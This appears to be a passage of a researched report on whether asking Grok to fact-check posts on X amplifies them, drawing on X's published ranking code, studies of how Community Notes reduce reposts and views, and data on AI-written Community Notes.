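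X's own notes suggest otherwise. In them, X describes the viewer's engagement history and the candidate posts as the inputs to the ranking model, and says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", a term that would normally include a simple count of replies. Since May 2026, the code has also fetched engagement counts for candidate posts, but X doesn't explain in the notes what it uses them for. In one of its examples, the codepointer article repeats the popular mistake of multiplying numbers of likes by weights, so X's description deserves more trust on this point, though it doesn't quite settle the matter.

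Counts do play a part outside the main formula, at least in recent versions. Mick reports that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it. X also runs a trial in which it shows strangers some new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, and early likes help decide which ones. But asking Grok for a fact-check doesn't add to these counts, because they are counts of likes. The trial also ends after two hours or 200 views, whereas users typically tag Grok more than five hours after the thread begins.

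Replies could also affect ranking more slowly, through training. Phoenix learned its predictions from what users did, so if people reply to a lot of posts about burst dams, a later version of the model should predict more replies to such posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes a similar point about organised campaigns to report a post, which subtract nothing directly but could still affect training. X doesn't give a retraining schedule in its notes. The For You feed drops posts after 48 hours, by Mick's account, so the model would have to learn from a request within a day or two for the same post to benefit.

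The top posts in Mei and colleagues' threads had a median of 39,304 views. At that number of views, one extra reply raises the reply rate by about 0.0025 percentage points. As a rough estimate, if Phoenix raised every later viewer's predicted chance of replying by the same amount, the post's score would rise by 0.00013 under the August weights, which is about half a percent of the 0.025 in the worked example.

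If we also assume that a quarter of the post's views are still to come and, purely for convenience, that views rise in proportion to the score, the post gains about 50 views. That is slightly above the break-even point of 44 if b equals c, but far below the break-even point of 440 if c is ten times b. The request adds no views if the asker would have replied anyway.

Training could also spread the effect beyond the posts that people ask about, though this is conjecture. If Grok has made people reply to dubious posts more often in general, Phoenix could learn to predict more replies to all such posts, and even a false post that nobody questioned would get a slightly higher score. A study comparing questioned posts with similar unquestioned ones would miss this harm, because scores would have risen in both groups.

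### Reading time and posts that fish for replies

Arguments hold people's attention, and a thread with a verdict from Grok may keep readers longer than one without. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing time has a weight of 0.004. Ten extra seconds would add 0.040 to a post's score, the same as raising the chance of a reply from 0.2 percent to 1 percent in the worked example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* advises against using the weights to convert seconds into likes, because the result depends on how the model scales its predictions. By early December, X was also rewarding the predicted chance that a viewer would open a post and stay at least ten seconds, with a weight that Mick puts at 0.385.

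But X has to predict reading time before the viewer opens the thread, and its notes don't list the presence of an AI reply among the model's inputs. Phoenix would first have to learn that posts like this one lead to long visits. Any effect through reading time therefore also depends on training, and there is no direct evidence of such an effect.

A recent change might stop predicted replies from raising the ranking of some posts. On 19 November 2026, X added labels for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the label for replies, the ranking ignores predicted replies to such a post. In the worked example, the flood photograph would then score 0.015 however likely the viewer was to challenge it. Mick couldn't confirm that the last switch was on, because it isn't in the public code, but thought it probably was. The label could catch accounts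 that post obvious errors to collect corrections, but probably not someone who sincerely believes that the dam burst and doesn't ask anyone to respond.

### How much the code can tell outsiders

All of this assumes that the published code resembles what X runs. After the January release, researchers told Engadget that it didn't offer the kind of transparency they needed to understand the platform (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release partly addressed this complaint by adding the weights. X also now provides a small trained version of Phoenix, which outside researchers could use to test how a reply in a viewer's history changes the scores of similar posts, although the full model might behave differently.

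The numbers also go out of date quickly. By early December, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. In October, Musk announced two more changes to the recommendations, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. Since 2023, X seems to have been giving replies less influence, except between friends. If so, the worry about AI replies was probably better founded when Grok first began answering in public than it is now.

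Even perfect code would not show how people respond to the feed. Narayanan argued that a recommendation system's effects come from a loop in which the ranking changes what people do and their behaviour then changes the ranking. Researchers can study that loop only by watching real users, preferably in an experiment.

### Experiments on feeds that rank by engagement

Researchers have run such experiments on engagement ranking as a whole. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those in a reverse-chronological feed. The political tweets the algorithm chose tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on.

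Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *detox for social media redesigning and diversifying feeds* describes a field experiment with a similar result on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats for two months around the 2024 election and assigned each to one of three ranking algorithms. The engagement-based algorithm amplified contentious posts and increased the moral outrage and political content in people's feeds.

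These findings make it more believable that a feed like X's gives extra reach to false posts that make people want to object. They don't show that objecting adds to that reach, because both experiments varied the ranking, not the replies. An experiment on V would keep the ranking fixed and add AI replies to a random half of the posts that users question. X could do this now by turning off Grok's replies to the other half, but that would measure only the effect of the answers, since users' requests would remain under both halves. On Bluesky, researchers could run their own fact-checking account and count how often their feeds showed each post.

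## How posts spread after a Community Note is attached

Nobody has run that experiment on AI replies, but several teams have estimated how Community Notes change a post's spread. After X attaches a note, people on average repost the original post roughly half as often as they otherwise would, and the post gets somewhat fewer views. But most notes appear after most of the spread has already happened, and most false posts never get one.

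### How X chooses which notes to display

Contributors rate each note, whether a person or an AI account wrote it, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To pass, a note needs helpful ratings from people with what X's help page calls "different points of view". AI accounts wrote 7.4 percent of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

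X works out those points of view from the ratings themselves, using a technique called matrix factorisation. Imagine a huge table with a row for every contributor and a column for every note. Most cells are empty, because each contributor rates only a few notes. The others contain 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful. The algorithm looks for the numbers that best reproduce these ratings, as the online explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out, using a sum of four terms:

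predicted rating = baseline + contributor's generosity + note's helpfulness + (contributor's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for ratings that people give because a note suits their side. The note's score is the helpfulness that remains after this effect is removed. In the data researchers have studied, X displayed notes that scored at least 0.40.

Suppose that contributors fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, that the baseline is 0.2, and that everyone is equally generous. Two notes then get these ratings:

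| Note | Camp −1 | Camp +1 | Helpful ratings overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 say helpful | 8 of 10 say helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 of 10 say helpful | 90 of 90 say helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Note B has more support overall, but X wouldn't display it. Its ratings are what you would expect if the note suited only one camp, so the viewpoint term explains the whole gap between the camps. The predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for contributors in the approving camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for those in the other. If 900 people from the approving camp had rated the note, almost 99 percent of its ratings would be favourable, but its score would still be 0.3. The real algorithm has to estimate everyone's viewpoint and has many more rules, but one-sided support isn't enough to get a note displayed, for the same reason.

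The rule makes it hard for one political side to take over the system, but it also means that a true note can fail because one side dislikes it. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, X users spread the false claim that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, but X displayed none of them because the raters didn't agree, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026).

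A displayed note can also disappear, because contributors keep rating it. Columbia Journalism Review described a note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy that reached helpful status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though the campaign may not have been the cause. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals.

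### Estimating what would have happened without the note

A simple comparison of posts with and without displayed notes would be misleading about how notes affect sharing. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that posts with displayed notes had a median of 432 reposts in their first 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts whose notes X hadn't displayed. This is more likely because popular posts attract more contributors to write and rate notes than because notes increase sharing.

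X avoided this problem in 2021 with an A/B test that showed notes to a random share of its users. Displaying a note reduced reposts by 25 to 34 percent. Random assignment makes this the best design for isolating a note's effect, but X ran the test on its own product and hasn't released the data. Outside researchers can't choose who sees a note, so they have looked for posts they can use to estimate what would have happened without one.

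Chuai and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reposts after a note appears with the change for similar posts without a displayed note. Suppose the flood photograph gets 100 reposts an hour before its note appears and 30 an hour afterwards. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because reposting slows as posts age. If a similar post without a displayed note went from 100 to 80 over the same hours, the photograph would probably have fallen to 80 too. The note then accounts for the drop from 80 to 30, a reduction of 62.5 percent.

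Chuai and colleagues studied 237,677 posts that contributors had written notes about between October 2022 and June 2024, matching posts with displayed notes to similar posts without displayed notes. Displaying a note reduced later reposts by an average of 62.0 percent. The reduction was 38.6 percent in the first hour and 68.2 percent in the twelfth.

This design assumes that reposts of both posts would have kept moving in parallel if no note had been attached. They did so before the notes appeared, which supports the assumption. But if a newspaper debunks the flood photograph, raters may quickly agree on a note while readers stop sharing the photograph because of the newspaper. The estimated effect of the note would then include the newspaper's effect.

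Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, reduced this risk by comparing posts whose notes narrowly passed or failed. Notes on 575 posts scored between 0.40 and 0.43 and were displayed, while notes on 711 posts scored between 0.37 and 0.40 and stayed hidden. Posts this close to the cutoff should be much alike. Reposts fell by 49.1 percent after display, replies by 32.4 percent and quotes by 34.6 percent. As a check, the researchers also paired posts that had spread almost identically until one of them got a note. The posts with notes then averaged 594 further reposts, compared with an estimated 1,250 had they not received one.

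A PNAS study of about 40,000 posts used a third approach, called synthetic control, which compares each post that has a note with a weighted mixture of several posts rather than with one similar post. Suppose the flood photograph has 700 reposts when its note appears. At the same age, post A has 500 reposts and post B has 1,000, and neither has a displayed note. A mixture of 60 percent A and 40 percent B also has 700 reposts. If A later reaches 900 and B reaches 1,900, the mixture reaches 1,300, a gain of 600, so the photograph should also have gained 600 reposts without the note. If it gained only 324, the note reduced its later reposts by 46 percent.

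The mixture has to match the post's whole path before the note, which makes it a better stand-in than a post that only has a similar author and topic, although the newspaper problem remains. On average, reposts fell by about 46 percent after X attached a note, likes by 44 percent, replies by 22 percent and views by 14 percent.

| Study | Basis of comparison | Reposts after display | Replies after display | Views after display | Reposts over the post's whole life |
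|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's own test (2021) | Random assignment | −25% to −34% | | | |
| Chuai and colleagues | Matched posts | −62% | | | |
| Renault and colleagues | Notes just above and below the threshold | −49% | −32% | | −16% |
| Synthetic-control study | Weighted mixtures of posts | −46% | −22% | −14% | −11% |

The estimates probably differ partly because the studies cover different periods. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the reduction was 24.5 percent for posts from the first month after the American launch and 70.5 percent by the end of the study period. Renault and colleagues' data ended about six months earlier. The true effects may be larger than these figures, because authors are more likely to delete a post after it gets a note, and a deleted post can't gain more reposts.

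### Why the launch of the programme seemed to change nothing

One study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict all of this. It examined what happened when X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December, after a small pilot in which only participants could see them. If notes reduce sharing, false posts with helpful notes should have started to get fewer reposts once the public could read the notes.

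Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that the notes affected reposts. After the American launch, false posts with helpful notes got 35.5 percent fewer reposts, relative to other posts that contributors had called misleading. But when the researchers ran the same comparison on posts that contributors had described as not misleading, reposts fell by 39.5 percent, even though X didn't display notes on those posts. Something else on the platform must have changed at about the same time.

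*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out how odd it is that largely the same researchers found both a 61 percent reduction in the spread of misleading posts and no effect on engagement. But the two studies measured different things. The 61 percent (62 in the version above) is the reduction in reposts after a note appears. The study of the launch looked at each post's total reposts, including all those from before the note. The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

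reduction in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × reduction after display

In Renault and colleagues' data, posts got half of their reposts within five hours and 80 percent within sixteen. The average note appeared after about 15.5 hours, when about a fifth of the reposts were still to come. Halving those remaining reposts would reduce the total by about 10 percent. Renault and colleagues estimate that the actual reduction was higher, at about 16 percent, because popular posts tend to get their notes sooner. The synthetic-control study's estimate of 11 percent implies that about a quarter of reposts came after the note.

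Notes were much slower when the programme began. In the study of the launch, notes took an average of 2.85 days to appear on a post after the American launch and 2.23 days after the worldwide one. The fastest took 80.2 minutes. According to earlier research that Chuai and colleagues cite, a typical post has already received half its views by then.

If only 5 percent of a post's reposts were still to come, and the note reduced those by 24.5 percent, as in the first month of the later data, the post's total would fall by 1.2 percent. The study could not have detected so small a change, since its first estimate, 35.5 percent, had a margin of error from 11 to 53 percent. The null result therefore doesn't mean that readers ignored the notes.

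The effect on X as a whole is smaller still, because few posts get a displayed note. Only about one note in ten was displayed in the data from Renault and colleagues and from Chuai and colleagues. If one false post in ten has a displayed note, and each of those loses 11 percent of its reposts, total reposts of false posts fall by about 1 percent. Notes go mostly to popular posts, so the actual reduction may be somewhat larger.

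In November 2025, X announced a trial of a new way of scoring notes in response to complaints that they appeared too slowly, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. These older figures may therefore understate the current effect of notes.

### Views fall, but less than reposts

Views are the more direct measure of amplification, and they fell by 14 percent, less than a third of the 46 percent fall in reposts. This difference makes sense because people can see a post without a repost, either by following the author or by having it recommended in their For You feeds. For example, if new reposts would have supplied 30 percent of the later views and nothing else changed, a 46 percent fall in reposts would reduce views by about 14 percent.

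Suppose the flood photograph would have had a million views without a note, 250,000 of them after the note's posting time. With the note, it gets 14 percent fewer of those later views, or 215,000, so V, the number of extra views, is −35,000. The note also appears in all 215,000 later views, whereas the median AI reply gets 44 views or fewer. As long as reading the note makes people less likely to believe the claim, there is no trade-off to calculate, because the note reduces both the number of people who see the claim and the share of them who believe it. But it does nothing for the people behind the 750,000 earlier views unless they come back to the post.

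Even if views fell by 14 percent on average, some group of posts could have gained views. The detailed results from Chuai and colleagues cover reposts, which fell for every kind of account examined. Notes reduced reposts less on posts by prominent accounts and on older posts. The reduction was 73.8 percent for unverified accounts and 58.9 percent for verified ones, and it was larger for accounts with few followers. It was 68.0 percent when the note appeared four to eight hours after the post and 46.1 percent when it took 20 to 24 hours.

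A post could lose reposts after a note is attached and still gain views if people came to stare at it. Quote posts mocking the author would be the most obvious way to draw them, but quotes fell by about a third in Renault and colleagues' study. However, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, cites evidence that notes can draw attention to misleading posts, and that accounts with such notes can gain likes, engagement and followers. It is hard to tell whether the note or the post brought the attention, because accounts tend to get notes when one of their posts is spreading quickly. Some authors may well benefit from the notoriety, but that doesn't seem to be the usual result.

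These results have a more serious limitation when applied to AI replies. The studies compared posts with displayed notes to posts whose notes were written but not displayed. Many posts in the second group probably also had many replies disputing the claim. If those disputes brought extra views to both groups, the comparison cancelled them out. The studies therefore measure the effect of displaying a correction on a post that people are already questioning, and can't show whether the questioning itself spread the post.

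### Whether X ranks posts with notes lower

Renault and colleagues state that X's algorithm didn't use notes to reduce a post's visibility, and attribute the whole fall in spread to how users reacted to the note. Chuai and colleagues cite X's own guide, which also stated that notes had no effect on how X displayed posts. In *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta likewise states that a note in its version of the system "won't affect who can see that content".

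The policy seems to have continued at X. It was still in place in May 2025, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*. X's description of the inputs to its 2026 ranking model also doesn't mention notes, though X could still apply a penalty outside the main formula. Columbia Journalism Review also described an algorithm, built on Community Notes, for highlighting posts that people with different viewpoints like. That algorithm would reward agreement rather than penalise posts with notes.

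Even without a penalty, the ranking model could give posts with notes lower scores if it learned to predict that people who see them engage less. Dividing the synthetic-control study's engagement figures by its figure for views gives about 37 percent fewer reposts, 35 percent fewer likes and 9 percent fewer replies per view after a note appears.

The score would fall only modestly, because replies drop less than likes after a note is attached and X gives replies a much larger weight. In the earlier worked example, the flood photograph scored 0.065 under the August 2026 weights for a viewer who follows the author and has a 1 percent chance of replying. With 35 percent fewer likes and 9 percent fewer replies per view, it would score 0.055, about 15 percent less.

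### Fewer replies, but angrier ones

Those arguments also become more hostile. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, collected 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 misleading posts from the first four months after notes became visible worldwide. They used language models to estimate how much anger, disgust and other emotions each reply expressed. They then used a regression discontinuity design to look for a sudden change when the note appeared, focusing on the 16 hours before and after. They assumed that, without the note, the tone of the replies would have changed only gradually.

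After a note appeared, anger in the replies rose by 13.2 percent, disgust by 4.7 percent and moral outrage, which the researchers defined as anger multiplied by disgust, by 16.0 percent. Disgust rose significantly only under political posts, while anger rose under other posts as well. The tone of replies had been fairly stable before the notes appeared, which makes it less likely that the threads would have turned nastier anyway. The researchers' manual checks suggest that people were mostly angry at the false post or its author rather than at the note.

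These changes look smaller in the underlying scores than they do as percentages. Average anger rose from 0.154 to 0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1. An angrier average reply also doesn't necessarily mean more anger in total. If replies fell by 22 percent, as in the synthetic-control study, and the average reply became 13.2 percent angrier, total anger under the post would fall by about 12 percent. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different posts.

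Average anger in the replies could also rise without anyone becoming angrier. A note may discourage people who would have written "how awful, stay safe everyone" under the flood photograph, while critics still reply. If 22 percent of replies disappeared and none of them contained any anger, the average anger score would rise from 0.154 to 0.197, more than the rise Chuai and colleagues found. The note probably both discourages friendly replies and provokes some hostile ones. The researchers see the result as a sign that people treat spreading falsehoods as a moral offence.

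The number of replies affects a post's amplification more than their tone does, because X's published weights are the same for furious and polite replies. The number of replies falls after a note is attached, although outrage could still bring a post more views in exceptional cases. In the outrage study, an average of 82 percent of a post's replies came before its note.

### How many false posts have no note

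In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, reported that 93.1 percent of the false claims about the US midterm elections it examined on X had no Community Note. Only 13 posts had one, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, who has 241.5 million followers, and none of these had a note.

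The percentage counts posts rather than distinct claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The 6.9 percent figure is 13 of about 188 posts. NewsGuard's election tracker listed 27 false claims in October, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), so many of the posts probably repeated the same claims. One claim that raters couldn't agree on might account for dozens of posts without notes. The count was taken before the election, and some notes may have appeared later.

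Two counts found that most of the false or misleading posts they sampled had no visible note. Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X hadn't displayed accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts, or 74 percent (Fortune, 2024). During two hurricanes that autumn, ISD, a think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation, found that only 10 percent of the widely shared false claims it sampled got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. The difference between these results doesn't show that the system got worse, because the two groups chose their posts in different ways.

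Just before an election, the two sides may disagree about almost everything, which makes it hard for a Community Note to win the agreement it needs to be displayed. The estimates of how notes affect reposts come only from posts whose notes won that agreement. A note that one side rejects might reduce reposts less if X displayed it anyway, so the 46 or 62 percent reduction may not apply to the posts that NewsGuard found without notes.

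### How much of this applies to AI replies

People who see a credible correction next to a false post are much less willing to share the post, even when the platform lets them. This finding probably does carry over from notes to AI replies, so someone who opens the thread under the flood photograph and reads Grok's answer may also be less willing to share the photograph.

This would prevent very few views, however. Suppose that 44 people read the AI reply, that one in 200 of them would otherwise have reposted the photograph, and that the reply halves that rate. It then prevents 0.11 reposts. If each repost would have reached 18 people, a tenth of the 184 followers of a typical person who tags Grok, the reply prevents about two views of the original post. The displayed note in the earlier example prevented 35,000. Even a slight boost from the ranking model would add more than two views.

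Most of the difference comes from where X puts the correction. A note stays on the post when someone reposts it, so that person's followers see the note too. Grok's answer is a separate reply, so someone who reposts the flood photograph after reading the answer sends their followers only the photograph.

A displayed note also adds no replies to the thread, whereas a request to Grok and its answer are both replies. But Grok's answers don't need approval, so they can correct false posts whose proposed notes are never approved for display, although nobody checks the answers before they appear.

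## Community Notes written by AI

AI can also draft Community Notes. On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build an AI note writer, whose notes would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", as The Week's *A new era for fact-checking on social media* (2025) reported. Unlike Grok's replies, AI drafts therefore need the same approval as human ones before they appear on a post.

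### From a request to a displayed note

The most detailed account of the system comes from X's own Community Notes team, in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. A new writer starts by submitting test notes, which nobody rates. According to X's developer guide, each note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source.

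X then checks the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass an abuse filter. A small language model also predicts how helpful contributors would find each note. At least 30 percent of the notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of displayed notes, and no more than 30 percent may score as low as the weakest twentieth of displayed notes. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process by June 2026, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

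None of these checks establishes that a note is true, because a working link may not support the note's claims. Some developers add their own check. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young explains that his bot reads the linked page to see whether it supports the note.

Once a writer is admitted, X limits how many notes it can submit each day according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (displayed notes − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes with enough ratings to count

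Under X's formula, an AI writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20 percent can submit 500. Of notes written by people, 10.4 percent are displayed and 9.0 percent are rated unhelpful. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4 percent, and an AI writer with that rate could submit five notes a day.

AI note writers choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' doubts. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, and a post needs several formal requests for a note to be included. The longest has about 24,400, and a single informal sign of doubt can be enough, such as X's example, "@grok is this true?" Someone who tags Grok may therefore get an AI reply and also unknowingly bring the post to the attention of AI note writers. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of Grok requests didn't predict whether a note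 was displayed, but they collected their data before this route existed.

X runs the largest AI writer itself, under the name Community Writer. It first estimates how likely a post is to end up with a displayed note, based on features such as its views, its text and its author's history. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes, and further AI checks reject drafts that seem unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to pass. After submitting a note, the Community Writer looks at the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems to be failing, sometimes after only three ratings. For posts on the longest list, this was the outcome over 28 days in June 2026:

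| Stage | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Judged worth an attempt | 116,649 |
| Note drafted | 76,787 |
| Note submitted | 8,981 |
| Note displayed | 946 |

About one post in 720 ended up with a displayed note this way. In the previous section's example of a post with a million views, the note appeared in 215,000 of them. A 1 in 720 chance of 215,000 views averages out to about 300 views of a correction, compared with 44 for the median AI reply. A request that puts a popular post on the list could therefore do more good through a possible note than through the answer the user asked for. But other people have often questioned a popular post already, and then one more request may make no difference.

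Contributors can see draft notes before the public does, so a false draft can still reach the public. Columbia Journalism Review described a false note about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, written by an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle. Someone took a screenshot of the note before contributors had finished rating it, and the screenshot spread the false claim.

### Whether AI notes are better than human ones

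R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts had written 31,464. X displayed AI notes about twice as often as human ones:

| Topic of the note | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
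| Satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |

Part of this gap comes from differences in what the two groups write. AI writers called the post misleading in every note, but people said the post wasn't misleading in 17.6 percent of theirs. If X displayed none of those human notes, the rate for the remaining human notes would be about 10.9 percent. AI writers also work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including ones that too few contributors will see.

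R Street also found that, among notes that had received a final verdict, 88.8 percent of the AI notes passed, compared with 68.5 percent of the human ones. AI notes seem to be better sourced and less argumentative. Their main weakness is correcting things that don't need it. Contributors who rated an AI note unhelpful said it wasn't needed 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. For example, one AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke.

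The high success rate for satire in the table doesn't necessarily contradict this. R Street assigned topics by searching for keywords in the notes, so the satire category probably consists largely of notes that recognised a post as satire. A note that took a joke literally would usually end up under another topic.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by using AI and human notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 on those posts. X displayed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones, the opposite of R Street's result. Yet the contributors who rated the notes tended to prefer the AI ones.

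Timing explains much of the difference. X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. X's algorithm pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings, which a simplified formula can illustrate:

score = quality × ratings / (ratings + 10)

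Suppose an AI note and a human note both have a quality of 0.5. The human note has 51 ratings, so it scores 0.42 and passes the 0.40 threshold, while the AI note has 22 ratings, so it scores 0.34 and stays hidden. The 10 in the formula is invented, but the real algorithm penalises late notes in the same way.

Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. Politically neutral contributors rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and the difference was nearly the same for left-leaning contributors. Right-leaning contributors rated AI notes only about 0.01 higher. AI notes might therefore do less to win agreement between the two sides than their average ratings suggest. X labels AI notes for raters, so the ratings may partly reflect how people feel about AI.

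When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). The share of AI notes that would have passed was also higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. AI notes did best relative to human notes on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The study tested only one AI writer, but its notes were at least as good as the human notes on the same posts, and their main disadvantage was that they arrived late.

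### Who runs the AI writers

AI's share of the notes grew quickly. By November 2025, the AI account Zesty Walnut Grackle was the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September, according to Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Over the seven months R Street studied, AI accounts wrote 13.9 percent of displayed notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3 percent, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Indicator also runs a public chart, the *AI Community Notes tracker*, which shows the share of notes written by AI alone or by AI and people together.

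It now appears that X runs most of the major AI writer accounts. Miller and colleagues disclosed in September that the Community Writer uses several accounts and wrote 52 percent of the notes displayed in June. In October, Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, reported that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). In May, Indicator had described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street had thought small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive ones, though it said it couldn't determine who ran them.

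The case for Community Notes as a check by users on the platform is weaker now that the company that runs the platform also compiles the lists of posts, sets the quotas, runs the scoring algorithm and writes about half of the notes that pass. The company also makes Grok, so an error in Grok's interpretation of a post could appear in both the AI reply and the draft note.

X defends its AI writer by saying that it has no special privileges and that people still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, faces the same quotas and has open-source code. Human approval guards against bad notes, since X can't publish what its AI writes without it. It helps less with false posts that the AI ignores, because contributors can't approve a note that nobody has drafted.

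X's own AI writer also has advantages over its outside competitors, although they all follow the same rules. It uses Grok models that can search all public posts on X, and X specially trained one of them on Community Notes data. DiResta would have to pay for access to X's posts or to Grok. X also prohibits using its content to train or fine-tune what it calls a foundation or frontier model, so an outside developer couldn't easily build an equivalent.

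### A bot for the midterms

DiResta built an AI note writer for false claims about the November 2026 elections. It monitors requests for notes about US elections. Several AI models choose posts, look for evidence, write drafts and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters.

Some claims, such as when polling places close, are easy to check, but rumours about something that has just happened are much harder. If someone posts a photograph of discarded envelopes as proof that officials are destroying votes, the bot has to find out where the photograph comes from and what happened. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and election officials may explain the incident only on Facebook or X, where the bot may not be able to read it. In that case, the bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the information somewhere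 else.

A correct draft may still fail to win agreement. Both people and AI writers proposed notes on the Spencer Pratt vote claim that failed, DiResta writes, even though California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials had all disputed the allegations of rigging. There was no shortage of drafts or evidence, so more AI writers probably wouldn't have helped in that case.

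X's quotas may steer AI writers away from such claims. A note that gets ten ratings but never wins agreement lowers the writer's hit rate, which reduces the number of notes the writer can submit. The Community Writer goes further and chooses posts that are likely to get a displayed note, which may not be the posts with the most harmful falsehoods. R Street's figures show that AI notes on politics can win agreement. But nearly all the false midterm posts that NewsGuard examined in October lacked a note, months after AI began writing half of all displayed notes.

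Professional fact-checkers have similar reservations. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. Many thought AI could help draft notes and find earlier fact-checks, but they also worried that it would invent sources or misunderstand local politics and language. Indicator suggested that a fact-checking organisation could run a bot that proposes a note on every post repeating a falsehood the organisation has already investigated. This would avoid much of the risk because the bot would only have to recognise the claim, though its notes would still need the raters' agreement.

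### Whether raters can keep up

Every draft needs ratings from volunteers. In June 2026, 54 percent of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. A large number of AI drafts could take raters' attention away from good notes written by people.

So far, AI notes seem to make better use of raters' time. In R Street's data, each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. The Community Writer accounted for 52 percent of displayed notes in June but 22 percent of ratings, so it produced almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as all the other writers combined, partly because it deletes failing drafts early.

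R Street estimates that if contributors rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,193 would pass, more than doubling the number of AI notes displayed. This is probably too optimistic because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate. Contributors may have skipped many of them because they looked weak or unnecessary. R Street also suggests adding AI raters whose ratings count less than those of humans. That would save time but weaken the human approval that separates these notes from Grok's replies.

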